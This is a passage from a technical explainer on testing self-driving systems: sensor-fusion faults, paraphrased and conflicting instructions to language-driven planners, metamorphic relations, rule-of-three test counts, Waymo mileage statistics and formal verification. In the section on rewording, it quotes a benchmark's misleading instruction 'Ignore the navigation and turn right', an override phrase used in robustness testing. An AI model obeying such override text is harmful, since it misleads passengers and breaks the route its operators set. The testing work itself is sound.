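Careful labelling can remove bad runs but can't add missing ones. Suppose the world model and the car's detector were trained on similar recordings, which contain few people wearing reflective strips at night. The detector may fail on such people, and the world model may never generate them. If nobody lists reflective strips as a required condition, new runs stop revealing new failures once the world model runs out of variety. This satisfies the stopping rule but is only weak evidence about how the car will perform on the road.

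Requesting reflective strips by name helps only if the generator draws them properly. It might produce a pedestrian with pale bands on their clothes but without the glare that headlights cause. The detector then detects an ordinary pedestrian, the car brakes, and the run is accepted as realistic and valid. A reviewer may also make the opposite mistake and reject a rare but real scene, such as a lorry lying across the road, because it looks like an artifact.

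The risk is smaller if the generator was trained on different recordings and sensors than the car's software, though unusual conditions are rare in most datasets. A more direct check is to recreate physical tests whose results are known, such as the Honda CR-V's failure to slow for reflective strips. If the same car's software brakes in the generated version, the generator is missing whatever caused the failure, and its night-time runs should not count as evidence for that condition.

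## What do additional sensors and language instructions add?

Most automated cars have several kinds of sensor, and a language-driven planner also receives instructions. The ten-factor description of a single moment can include these sensors and instructions with five more factors of four values each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Camera | clean, degraded, delayed, absent |
| Lidar | clean, degraded, delayed, absent |
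| Radar | clean, degraded, delayed, absent |
| Command | go straight on, turn left, turn right, pull over |
| Phrasing | standard, reworded, vague, misspelt |

The number of cells grows 1,024-fold, but the number of value pairs little more than doubles.

| | Ten factors | Fifteen factors |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| Value pairs | 720 | 1,680 |
| Value triples | 7,680 | 29,120 |
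| Tests that are certainly enough for all pairs | 102 | 116 |

Pairwise testing needs only 14 more tests to cover three sensors and a command, but a faulty sensor can make the rest of a test meaningless. One test with all three sensors absent covers 105 value pairs, including "pedestrian, at night without street lamps", although the car can't see the pedestrian. If a tester picks the values at random, all three sensors are clean in only one test out of 64 on average, or about two of the 116. If the car stops in the other tests because of a faulty sensor, the tester learns little about how it copes with darkness.

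It is safer to keep the original 102 tests with clean sensors and a standard command, and add a second set for the new factors. Even then, covering pairs of values is a weak target. On average, 116 random tests miss about 16% of the value triples and 64% of four-way combinations such as "camera degraded, lidar degraded, no street lamps, pedestrian".

### Faults between the sensors

Fusion combines data from several sensors into one description of the surroundings. Tests of each sensor alone don't cover fusion, so they can't show what the system does when the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't.

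Using several sensors also introduces timing and alignment errors between them. If the lidar data are 0.2 s older than the camera image, a cyclist crossing at 5 m/s appears in two places a metre apart. The fusion step may then report two cyclists or discard a correct measurement. If the camera is misaligned by 1°, an object 50 m away appears about 0.9 m from its true position. A common cause can also affect several sensors at once, as when spray from a lorry covers the camera lens and scatters the lidar's light.

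In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested such faults on six networks that detect objects with camera and lidar. They altered recordings from nuScenes, a public collection of drives, in 16 ways. Ten were single problems, such as fog, lost camera views or poor alignment. The other six paired each of two camera failures with each of three lidar failures. For each problem, they divided average accuracy across three severity levels by accuracy on clean data.

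On average, the most robust network kept 67% of its accuracy and the least robust kept 55%. The network with the best score on clean data kept 62%, so clean-data performance was a poor guide to robustness. Losing camera views or part of the lidar's returning signal had little effect, but losing both at once did serious harm, which testing each failure separately would have missed.

Fog and timing errors did little additional harm at the second severity level but a great deal at the third, where visibility in fog fell to 50 m. A value such as "delayed" is therefore too coarse, because a single test with a mild delay would cover it. The benchmark also scores only detections on recordings and does not assess driving.

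In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) injected 16 camera faults and eight lidar faults into Baidu's Apollo driving system in simulation. The table gives the average number of safety violations in 100 scenarios.

| Fault | On the camera | On the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor turned | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
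| Rain | 10.2 | 85.8 (rain and snow) |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

The lidar could make up for a misaligned camera, but not vice versa. When the two sensors lost different information, each could often fill in for the other. Strong light removed the same information from both, and violations became significantly more frequent. No other sensor could correct the camera's colour errors, so when the image had a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped.

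The team searched for the fault settings that caused the most trouble, so these counts are not failure rates for real traffic. Violations also included blocking someone or not reaching the destination, so the 95 may not all have been dangerous. But the team used a real vehicle to reproduce more than 60% of the violations it had found.

The most important sensor depends on the design. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied eight disturbances to the camera and three to the radar in five fusion designs, where the camera faults did more damage. Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare because, as *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) points out, the benchmarks differ in how they corrupt the data, how severely they do so, and how they evaluate the result.

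Robot manipulation offers further evidence that faults interact. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested models that control a simulated robot arm from images and a written instruction. One model completed 97.1% of its tasks normally, 59.7% from a changed camera position and 76.7% with image noise. If the two changes acted independently, its success with both would be

59.7% × 76.7% / 97.1% ≈ 47%

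Using this model, the team tested pairs drawn from six kinds of change in 2,000 runs each. Success rates were consistently lower than those predicted by multiplying the success rates from single-fault tests.

### When does redundancy reduce the number of tests?

More sensors can make testing easier if each has its own detector and a simple rule combines the results. Suppose the car brakes when any one of three detectors reports an obstacle. A tester can check each detector against the ten outside factors and the state of its own sensor, which gives 3 × 4¹¹ ≈ 12.6 million cells. Testing the outside factors with all three sensor states together would take 4¹³ ≈ 67 million cells. The braking rule needs only eight tests, one for each combination of the three detectors' outputs.

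This saving disappears if a single network receives the data from all the sensors, because its response to a blurred image may depend on the radar data. Each sensor after the first also adds two variables, its time offset and its alignment relative to the first. If each variable has four values, two extra sensors multiply the number of cells by 4⁴ = 256.

Separate detectors don't protect against common causes of failure either, unless someone compares their results cell by cell. Multiplying their miss rates is misleading, as it is for consecutive frames. If spray makes each detector miss 1% of pedestrians, both may miss the same 1%, rather than the 0.01% that multiplying the rates gives.

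### Instructions have no natural grid

A tester can divide speed into intervals, but there is no obvious list of all the ways to ask for a left turn. Testers usually group instructions by meaning into equivalence classes. Each class contains all the wordings that should lead to the same behaviour in a given scene, and testers sample a few from each.

Whether two instructions are equivalent depends on the scene. "Take the next left" and "turn left at the lights" mean the same thing if the next left is at the traffic lights, but not if there is a side street on the left before them. A list of paraphrases checked without looking at the road may therefore contain mistakes.

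Small changes in wording can matter. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) describes robot task instructions that one language model paraphrased and another checked. The checks removed 118 paraphrases. One of them used "drop" where the original called for careful placement, yet an automatic similarity measure scored the two sentences at 0.93 out of a maximum of 1. That measure alone caught only three of the 118.

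Other kinds of instruction need their own classes, because the right response isn't simply to carry them out:

- With an ambiguous instruction, such as "turn up ahead" at a crossroads, the car could ask, follow its planned route or continue safely.
- An instruction may contradict the scene, for example "turn left" where there is no road on the left.
- An instruction may contradict the traffic rules, such as "keep going" at a red light.

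Text in the scene is harder to classify. A vision-language model may read a diversion sign, a shop name and a slogan on the back of a bus, but only the diversion sign should affect the route. "Stop here" is binding on a road sign but not on an advertisement, so a tester has to vary who or what displays the text as well as its wording, and combine both with what the passenger has asked for.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested six planners on six requests that conflicted with safety or could not be carried out. The correct response was to refuse, fall back to a safe action or carry out a restricted version of the request. The planners gave three fully correct responses in 36 trials, all of them refusals. One planner, LMDrive, stayed safe in five of its six cases but gave the correct response in only two. Checking only for collisions would have missed this difference between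 staying safe and responding correctly.

### Does rewording change how a car drives?

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) changed the instructions given to two planners and kept the simulated routes, traffic and weather the same. They produced eight variants of each kind for every route. The table gives the driving score, which again reflects route completion and infractions.

| Instructions | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, full set | BEVDriver, full set |
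|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrased | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| With typing errors | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

Paraphrasing the instructions lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points on the short routes but raised it by five on the full set. Typing errors raised the score by nine points on the full set when the variants came from fixed templates, but lowered it by five when GPT-4o wrote them. A higher score after typing errors suggests that the wording affects the driving in ways unrelated to its meaning, or that scores vary a good deal between runs, so it is not evidence of robustness.

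Scores for the lower two categories of instruction also need careful interpretation. "Make a turn up ahead" no longer specifies a direction, so a lower score partly reflects missing information. In the misleading examples, "Ignore the navigation and turn right" replaces the instruction to turn left, so a planner that follows the only command it has scores lower for leaving the route. Whether leaving the route is a fault depends on who has the authority to change it.

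Infraction penalties can also be misleading. On the full set, BEVDriver had fewer infractions with all four kinds of changed instruction, but it also completed 14 to 28 percentage points less of the routes, so it had less opportunity to break the rules.

You et al. tested whether a planner can follow either of two conflicting instructions in the same scene. A planner that ignores the instruction and always turns left would still succeed on half of the requests in a balanced test of "left" and "straight on", so the team also counted the pairs in which both requests succeeded. Each planner completed 384 simulated drives, covering 64 scenes with two instructions and three wordings of each.

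| Planner | Single requests completed | Both requests completed | Both, by looser criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 12.2% | 0% | 18.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.1% | 1.0% | 30.7% |
| SimLingo | 7.8% | 1.0% | 35.9% |

Across the six main planners, 93.2% of the successful drives had no successful counterpart with the opposite instruction. By the looser criteria, some planners responded to the instruction but did not carry it out completely. In reconstructions of real scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 had a driving score of 97 out of 100 and never collided or left the road, but it completed no pair of opposite instructions by either standard.

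No planner completed both requests with all three wordings. SimLingo looked robust to changes in wording because it failed 113 of the 128 instructions with every wording. Its result changed with the wording for only nine instructions, but those nine were 60% of the 15 it completed with at least one wording.

*SimLingo* (2025) reports that adding training examples with different instructions for the same scene raised instruction-following success from 28% to 73% on its own test. Success on that test was based on predicted actions, whereas *Language2Drive* required the car to complete whole manoeuvres. This difference may explain much of the gap between 73% on the first test and 8% on the second.

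### What robot arms add to the evidence

Few studies of reworded instructions concern driving, so results from simulated robot arms are useful, though their percentages don't carry over to cars. In Fei and colleagues' tests, more complex instructions lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points across ten models. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 97% to 82%. But the model had partly learned which task belonged to which scene, so it did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all, and it usually reached for the original object when the team named a different one.

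Instructions have a larger effect when the scene alone doesn't identify the task. *CoBoVLA* (2026) compares models that completed 97–99% of a set of ten tasks with the standard instructions but only 46–76% with paraphrases from LIBERO-Para, a collection of reworded instructions for robot arms. All ten tasks share one scene, so a model needs the instruction to tell them apart. Driving tests should likewise use junctions with more than one open road.

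A model that tolerates changes in its images may not tolerate changes in the wording of its instructions. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51% to 82% across models, and the model with the best average under other disturbances ranked fourth. The kind of wording change also matters, so treating "phrasing" as a single factor hides differences. For one robot model in *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), heavier typing errors lowered the score from 61 to 42.5, while paraphrases left it at 61 to 62 at every level.

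### Checking a relation instead of an answer

Each of the billion cells would need a test oracle, and for most of them nobody can state a single correct trajectory. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by running the system on an input and a changed version of it, then checking a relation that should hold between the two outputs.

Suppose a planner receives the same images and motion history twice, with two ways of asking for a left turn. Let *τ*(*p*) be its trajectory for phrasing *p*. The relation is

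distance(*τ*(*p*₁), *τ*(*p*₂)) ≤ *δ*

where *δ* is a tolerance. The table gives made-up positions in metres ahead of the car and metres to its left.

| Instruction | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn left at the next junction" | 8, 0 | 15, 1 | 20, 5 |
| "Take the next left" | 8, 0 | 15, 2 | 19, 7 |
| Distance apart | 0 m | 1.0 m | 2.2 m |

The greatest distance is 2.2 m, so the pair violates the relation if *δ* is 1 m and satisfies it if *δ* is 3 m. The tester doesn't need to know the right trajectory, but a violation doesn't show which output is wrong, and both may be good left turns. Some planners choose among several trajectories at random, so a tester should first run the same wording repeatedly and measure how much the output varies.

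Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, show how much the results depend on *δ*. They tested five robot models with five relations. The arm's path should not change much when a verb is replaced with a synonym, the brightness changes or a distant object is added, but it should change when the instruction is negated or the target is moved. They ran 9,320 pairs of tests, each starting from a task the robot had completed, and also used an ordinary oracle to check whether the robot completed the changed task.

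| Tolerance | Only the relation failed | Only the ordinary oracle found a failure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3,527 | 640 | 3,655 |
| 20 cm | 1,991 | 1,776 | 2,519 |
| 30 cm | 882 | 2,877 | 1,418 |

The share of pairs that violated a relation was 77% at the strictest tolerance, 48% at the middle one and 25% at the loosest. These figures mostly reflect how the team chose the tolerances, which were near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so they don't measure how unreliable the robots are. But two experts reviewed 192 failures and found that the relations had exposed collisions and unstable movements missed by an oracle that checked only the object's final position.

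A tester can check responses to paraphrased instructions without setting a fixed tolerance by comparing distances between outputs. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) checks whether a robot's action after a paraphrase is closer to its action for the original instruction than to its actions for nine other tasks in the same scene. For a car, the output for "take the next left" should be closer to the output for "turn left" than to the output for "go straight on".

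A more serious weakness of the paraphrase relation is that a planner that ignores instructions satisfies it perfectly. Testers therefore need a second relation, under which opposite instructions must produce different trajectories. You et al. report figures for such a check. In 441 pairs based on recorded scenes, two acceptable reference trajectories were 3.96 m apart on average, but the trajectories of four planners given opposite instructions differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 m.

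To test a system that combines camera and lidar data, a tester can insert a parked van at the same position in both. *MultiTest* (2024) automates such insertions. If the system listed a cyclist 15 m away and a car 40 m away before the change, it should still list both afterwards. If the cyclist is missing from the new list, the tester has found a probable fault without knowing how many road users the scene contains.

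This relation fails if the van hides the car, so the tester has to check the lines of sight. It also fails if the system falsely detected a car 40 m away and no longer does so after the change. If the system misses the cyclist in both versions, the relation holds even though the result is dangerous.

Tian and colleagues apply a similar relation to whole drives. If Apollo drives without a violation when its sensors work, it should also do so with a sensor fault. This separates the effect of the fault from problems Apollo has anyway. But a car that detects a broken lidar and pulls over violates the relation because it has not reached its destination, even though pulling over is the right response. A better relation for severe faults would allow the car to slow down or stop safely, but not to drive faster or pass closer to people than it does with working sensors.

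## At what point does exhaustive coverage become infeasible?

The answer depends on what the tests have to exhaust. They could run every possible sensor input, visit every cell once, or test every cell often enough to limit its failure rate. In one year, a simulator that completes 1,000 tests a second could do any one of these:

- run every possible image of four grey pixels;
- visit every cell of a description with 17 four-valued factors;
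- show that the car fails less than once in 10,000 tests in each cell of the ten-factor description.

### Every possible image

A colour image of 1920 × 1080 pixels consists of 6,220,800 numbers, and a camera typically stores each in 8 bits. That makes 2^49,766,400 possible images, a number with almost 15 million digits.

Faster computers don't make exhaustive testing feasible, because the number of possible images grows too quickly with image size. A grey image of 2 × 2 pixels has 4.3 billion possible versions, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take 50 days. At the same rate, testing every 3 × 3 image would take 150 billion years. Excluding visual noise doesn't solve the problem either, because even if only one image in 10^1,000,000 could come from a real road, the number of such images would still have about 14 million digits, and nobody knows how to list them.

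### How many clean tests does a limit on failures need?

Testing every cell once takes far fewer tests than testing each one repeatedly, but a single pass is weak evidence because a car that fails half the time in some cell has a 50% chance of passing the only test there.

Suppose the car fails with probability *p* in each test of a cell. It then passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean tests to bring this probability down to 5%:

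(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. By the same approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, *n* tests without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A limit of 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 tests in total if one fails.

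The table applies this to the ten-factor description, the fifteen-factor version with sensor states and instructions, and the sequences in which distance, relative motion and occlusion vary over five moments.

| What the tests cover | Number | Once each | 30,000 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten factors, one moment | 2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million | 17 minutes | about 1 year |
| Fifteen factors, one moment | 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion | 12 days | about 1,000 years |
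| Five moments, only neighbouring changes | 9.2 × 10¹⁰ | about 3 years | 88,000 years |
| Five moments, any changes | 2⁴⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³ | about 560 years | 17 million years |

A simulator a thousand times faster would bring 88,000 years down to 88. But five more four-valued factors would use up the whole gain.

### What the running times take for granted

A thousand tests a second is an optimistic assumption. Each test covers five moments half a second apart, or two seconds of driving, so the simulator would have to generate the camera images and run the planner 2,000 times faster than real time. On a test track with one run every ten minutes, day and night, visiting each of the million cells once would take about 20 years.

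The tests in a cell also have to be independent and to vary, in realistic proportions, any conditions the cell doesn't specify. Replaying one scene 30,000 times in a deterministic simulator counts as one test. A person or program also has to judge every result instantly and correctly.

The times assume that no test fails, which is unlikely even for a good car. If the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵ in every cell, a tenth of the limit, about a quarter of the cells will still have at least one failure in 30,000 tests. These roughly 270,000 cells need further testing.

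The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately, so a car whose failure rate is just over the limit in every cell would still pass in 5% of them, or about 52,000. Keeping the chance of passing any bad cell below 5% requires about 169,000 clean tests per cell, which increases the year in the first row to 5.6 years.

A looser limit requires far fewer tests. SMIRK's requirement allowed its detector to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. Ruling out a higher rate takes only 42 tests per cell without a miss, so a simulator could test all million cells in about 12 hours. Exhaustive testing of a coarse grid is realistic for claims of this strength, but not for the much stronger claims that a driverless vehicle needs.

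### Sampling from traffic instead of filling the grid

If a tester draws 30,000 situations at random from the traffic the car will meet and the car handles them all, then by the rule of three its overall failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. This holds whether the description has a million cells or 2⁴⁴, because the rule doesn't use the number of cells.

The drawback is that rare cells have almost no effect on the result. Suppose one situation in 100,000 involves a road worker in reflective strips on an unlit road. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30,000 draws includes one. The car could hit the worker in every such situation and still fail in only 10⁻⁵ of all situations, well within the limit.

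If the overall failure rate is at most *B*, the failure rate in a cell that makes up a share *s* of the driving can still be as high as *B*/*s*. With *B* = 10⁻⁴, a cell with one-thousandth of the driving can have a failure rate of 10%, and a cell with less than one ten-thousandth can have a failure rate of 100%. Showing that the failure rate in the road-worker cell is below 10⁻⁴ would take three billion random draws from all driving, or 30,000 staged tests of that cell alone.

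Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argues that the aggregate safety dashboards robotaxi companies publish can understate the importance of unusual cases, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### The old limits from aviation

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

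Testing faster than real time would still take too long. A flight-control system processes about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the allowed probability of failure per input is only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes 1.1 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure, or 34,000 years at 1,000 tests a second. Butler and Finelli add that a tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

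They also examined the popular shortcut of fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same limit with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and update it. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing will survive another *t* hours with probability

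*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Good design and an experienced team justify a more favourable starting belief, but the benefit is limited. An observer who claims a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand-hour test must essentially have believed that figure before the test began.

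The two papers are about extreme targets and do not show that software reliability can never be measured. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all of them. Butler and Finelli define "ultrareliable" as fewer than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. The EU's indicative limit for automated vehicles, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, is at that boundary.

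### Have robotaxis now driven far enough?

In *Driving to Safety* (RAND, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the formula above, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 mph, so Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

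Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has probably driven that distance since, with its fleet already in service. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. At the pace it gave in an earlier update, more than 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in early July.

A fleet that drives the required number of miles passes the test only if those miles are free of deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes that involved a Waymo car, none of which appears to have been the Waymo's fault. Two happened before the end of June. The third happened in Dallas in August, when a car hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

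The result depends on which of these deaths count. If none do, the 271.3 million miles give an upper limit of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human figure. If the two earlier deaths count, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3 and the limit rises to 2.3, about twice the human figure. Waymo would then need a total of roughly 580 million miles, with no further deaths, to bring the limit down to the human figure. Counting the two deaths is unfair to Waymo because the national figure counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved. But excluding them favors Waymo, because the national figure also includes crashes that the driver could not have avoided.

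Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take 8.8 billion miles to estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20%. Driving that far at 4 million miles a week would take about 42 years.

More frequent harm is easier to measure. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. An independent IIHS study of about 50 million earlier miles found 81% fewer injury crashes, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Mileage is now good evidence about injuries in the places where Waymo drives.

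The evidence from Waymo's total mileage is much weaker when divided by city or driving conditions. Only 8.6 million of the miles were in Atlanta. Even with no deaths there, those miles would only limit the death rate to about 35 per 100 million miles, 32 times the human rate. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers overall but 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the total includes almost no driving in snow. Another 100 million miles in the same cities would therefore add almost no support to a claim about winter roads.

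### When the failures are all different

How much a team learns from a long test also depends on how failures are distributed among their causes. Two hypothetical cars each fail once per million miles. One has ten triggering conditions, each occurring once in 10 million miles, and the other has 10,000, each occurring once in 10 billion miles. Each car's team drives 30 million miles and permanently fixes every cause the first time it appears.

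| | Ten causes | 10,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Causes found in 30 million miles | 9 or 10 | about 30 |
| Failure rate removed | about 95% | about 0.3% |
| Miles needed to remove 95% | 30 million | 30 billion |

The second car has a heavy tail of risk, meaning that very rare conditions together account for a large share of the total. Its engineers fix more problems than the other team, but their car barely improves. The warning sign of a heavy tail is that nearly every failure has a new cause.

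Tesla's robotaxis in Austin recently began running until 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. Elon Musk said they don't run later because the company is still working on pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark", the Los Angeles Times reports. That cell combines at least four factors (animal, colour, road surface and light), and a team could drive for a long time before encountering it by chance.

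Nobody can determine the shape of the tail from a fleet's total mileage, but conventional software does have long tails of rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. In their own example of a command and control system, the mean time to failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Testing had exposed the frequent faults first, so each later fix improved reliability less.

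### The count restarts with each update

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one on the road. In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes a message in which Strigini says that the RAND report's inference requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, and that year's software is no guide to a car in 2026.

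Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every month. Each version covers about 17 million miles before the next one replaces it. Even if nobody dies, that is only enough to bound a version's death rate at about 17 per 100 million miles, 16 times the human rate. A version would have to stay unchanged for 16 months to reach 275 million miles. The simulated grid has the same problem, because a year-long run would finish eleven months after the version it tested had been replaced.

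A full restart may be needed even when an update changes only a few lines. Engineers in other fields carry trust over from one model to the next when the changes are small, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody can measure the similarity of two programs in a way that shows how much trust to keep. They add that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the new version for a long time.

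Retraining makes this harder still because it can change any of the network's weights. New examples of snow may alter how the network responds to reflective strips, whereas a programmer who changes the braking code can show that the steering code is untouched. The old tests are still worth repeating after retraining, but their earlier results don't count towards *n*.

### Proving a whole region at once

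If a network is small and takes only a few numbers as input, formal verification can still cover every point of a region by mathematical proof. Aircraft collision avoidance is the standard example.

The DLR team divided the inputs of VerticalCAS into 55,296,000 cells. A simulator could visit each cell once in about 15 hours, or 30,000 times in about 53 years. A proof treats each cell as a whole, while even 30,000 visits per cell would test only isolated points, because altitude and time are continuous and every cell contains infinitely many values.

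A toy network is enough to show the method. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

*a* = relu(*x*₁)

*b* = relu(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 0.5 + *a* − *b*

Suppose *y* is the network's score for "climb" minus its score for "descend", and climbing is right for every input in this range. Then *y* must never fall below zero. The verifier passes the whole range through the network, rather than testing individual values, and calculates the lowest and highest result at each step.

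| Range of *x*₁ | *a* | *b* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.5 |

The first row is inconclusive. It allows *y* to be negative, but only by combining the lowest *a* with the highest *b*, which can't occur together because both depend on *x*₁. Splitting the range in half tightens the bounds enough to show that neither half can produce a negative *y*, so the requirement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs. The verifier keeps splitting any range that stays inconclusive until it proves the requirement or finds an input that violates it.

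Some verifiers split on the neurons instead. Once the verifier fixes which neurons output zero and which pass their sum on, the network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can find its minimum. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues used this approach on networks with five inputs and 300 neurons each, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. They proved, among other properties, that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated distances and speeds.

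Three hundred neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on/off patterns. The proof is feasible only because most neurons can't switch within a small region, which leaves far fewer patterns to check.

### Why the proofs stop at the camera

Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 6.2 million numbers in a camera image gives 2^6,220,800. Splitting on neurons instead avoids this dependence on input size, but the number of cases still grows too quickly because image networks have far more neurons and the slack in the ranges grows from layer to layer. Stefani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that formal methods are exact but still often struggle to scale to deep networks. A language-driven planner such as Impromptu-VLA, with 3 billion parameters, is far larger than the networks in *Reluplex*.

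More computing power might ease that problem, but it wouldn't help with specifying what to prove. "Straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges for an angle and a speed, but there is no formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian, which is why detectors have to be trained.

Verifiers of image networks therefore usually prove a more modest claim, that if the network recognises the pedestrian in one particular photograph, it still does so when each number in the image changes by up to, say, two brightness steps out of 255. This covers up to 5^6,220,800 images, nearly all of them the same photograph with faint noise. If the pedestrian wears a black shirt and stands in front of a white wall, moving them one pixel to the left changes the numbers along the shirt's edge by about 200 steps, so the new image falls outside the proof.

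Proofs about numeric inputs are limited too because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. For example, a verified collision-avoidance network gives the right advice for the altitude it receives, but if the altimeter is off by 300 ft, the aircraft may still collide even though the proof holds.

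A single car can contain both components that can be checked exhaustively and components that can't. A rule that decides whether to brake may have two numeric inputs, distance and closing speed, and an engineer can prove that it brakes in time for every combination of them. But the distance comes from a neural network that processes camera images, and for that network the engineer has to rely on the number of tests run.

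## How can a safety case argue from incomplete coverage?

A safety case can work with incomplete coverage if it states which conditions the tests reached, how well the system performed in them, and why the risk in the remaining conditions is acceptable. Engineers set this out as a main claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the evidence for each.

### A short argument for pedestrian detection

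A manufacturer describes a city taxi's surroundings with the ten factors used so far, plus the pedestrian's clothing. It claims that, within the ODD, the taxi detects a pedestrian too late to avoid a collision in fewer than one in 10,000 encounters. Four smaller claims support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The factors are the right ones | Hazard analysis, crash records, known triggering conditions | A condition missing from the list, such as a wet camera lens, changes the results |
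| The tests tried the required combinations | Coverage report with the factors, the value of *t* and the type of test | Some simulated night scenes turn out to be as bright as dusk |
| The results were good enough in each | Number of independent tests and failures per combination, for the current software | Most tests in a cell show the same pedestrian in front of the same wall |
| The remaining conditions are rare or guarded | Traffic data, ODD limits, tests of the run-time monitor | The monitor overlooks the same pedestrians as the detector |

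Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such a doubt a defeater in the safety-case templates they wrote at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory. Some defeaters are reasons to believe that a claim is false, such as a track test in which the taxi hits a dummy dressed as a road worker. Others only weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. For example, if no test pedestrian wore reflective strips, the taxi's average score is not evidence that it detects people who do, although it may.

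The claims about results and remaining conditions also have to add up to the main claim:

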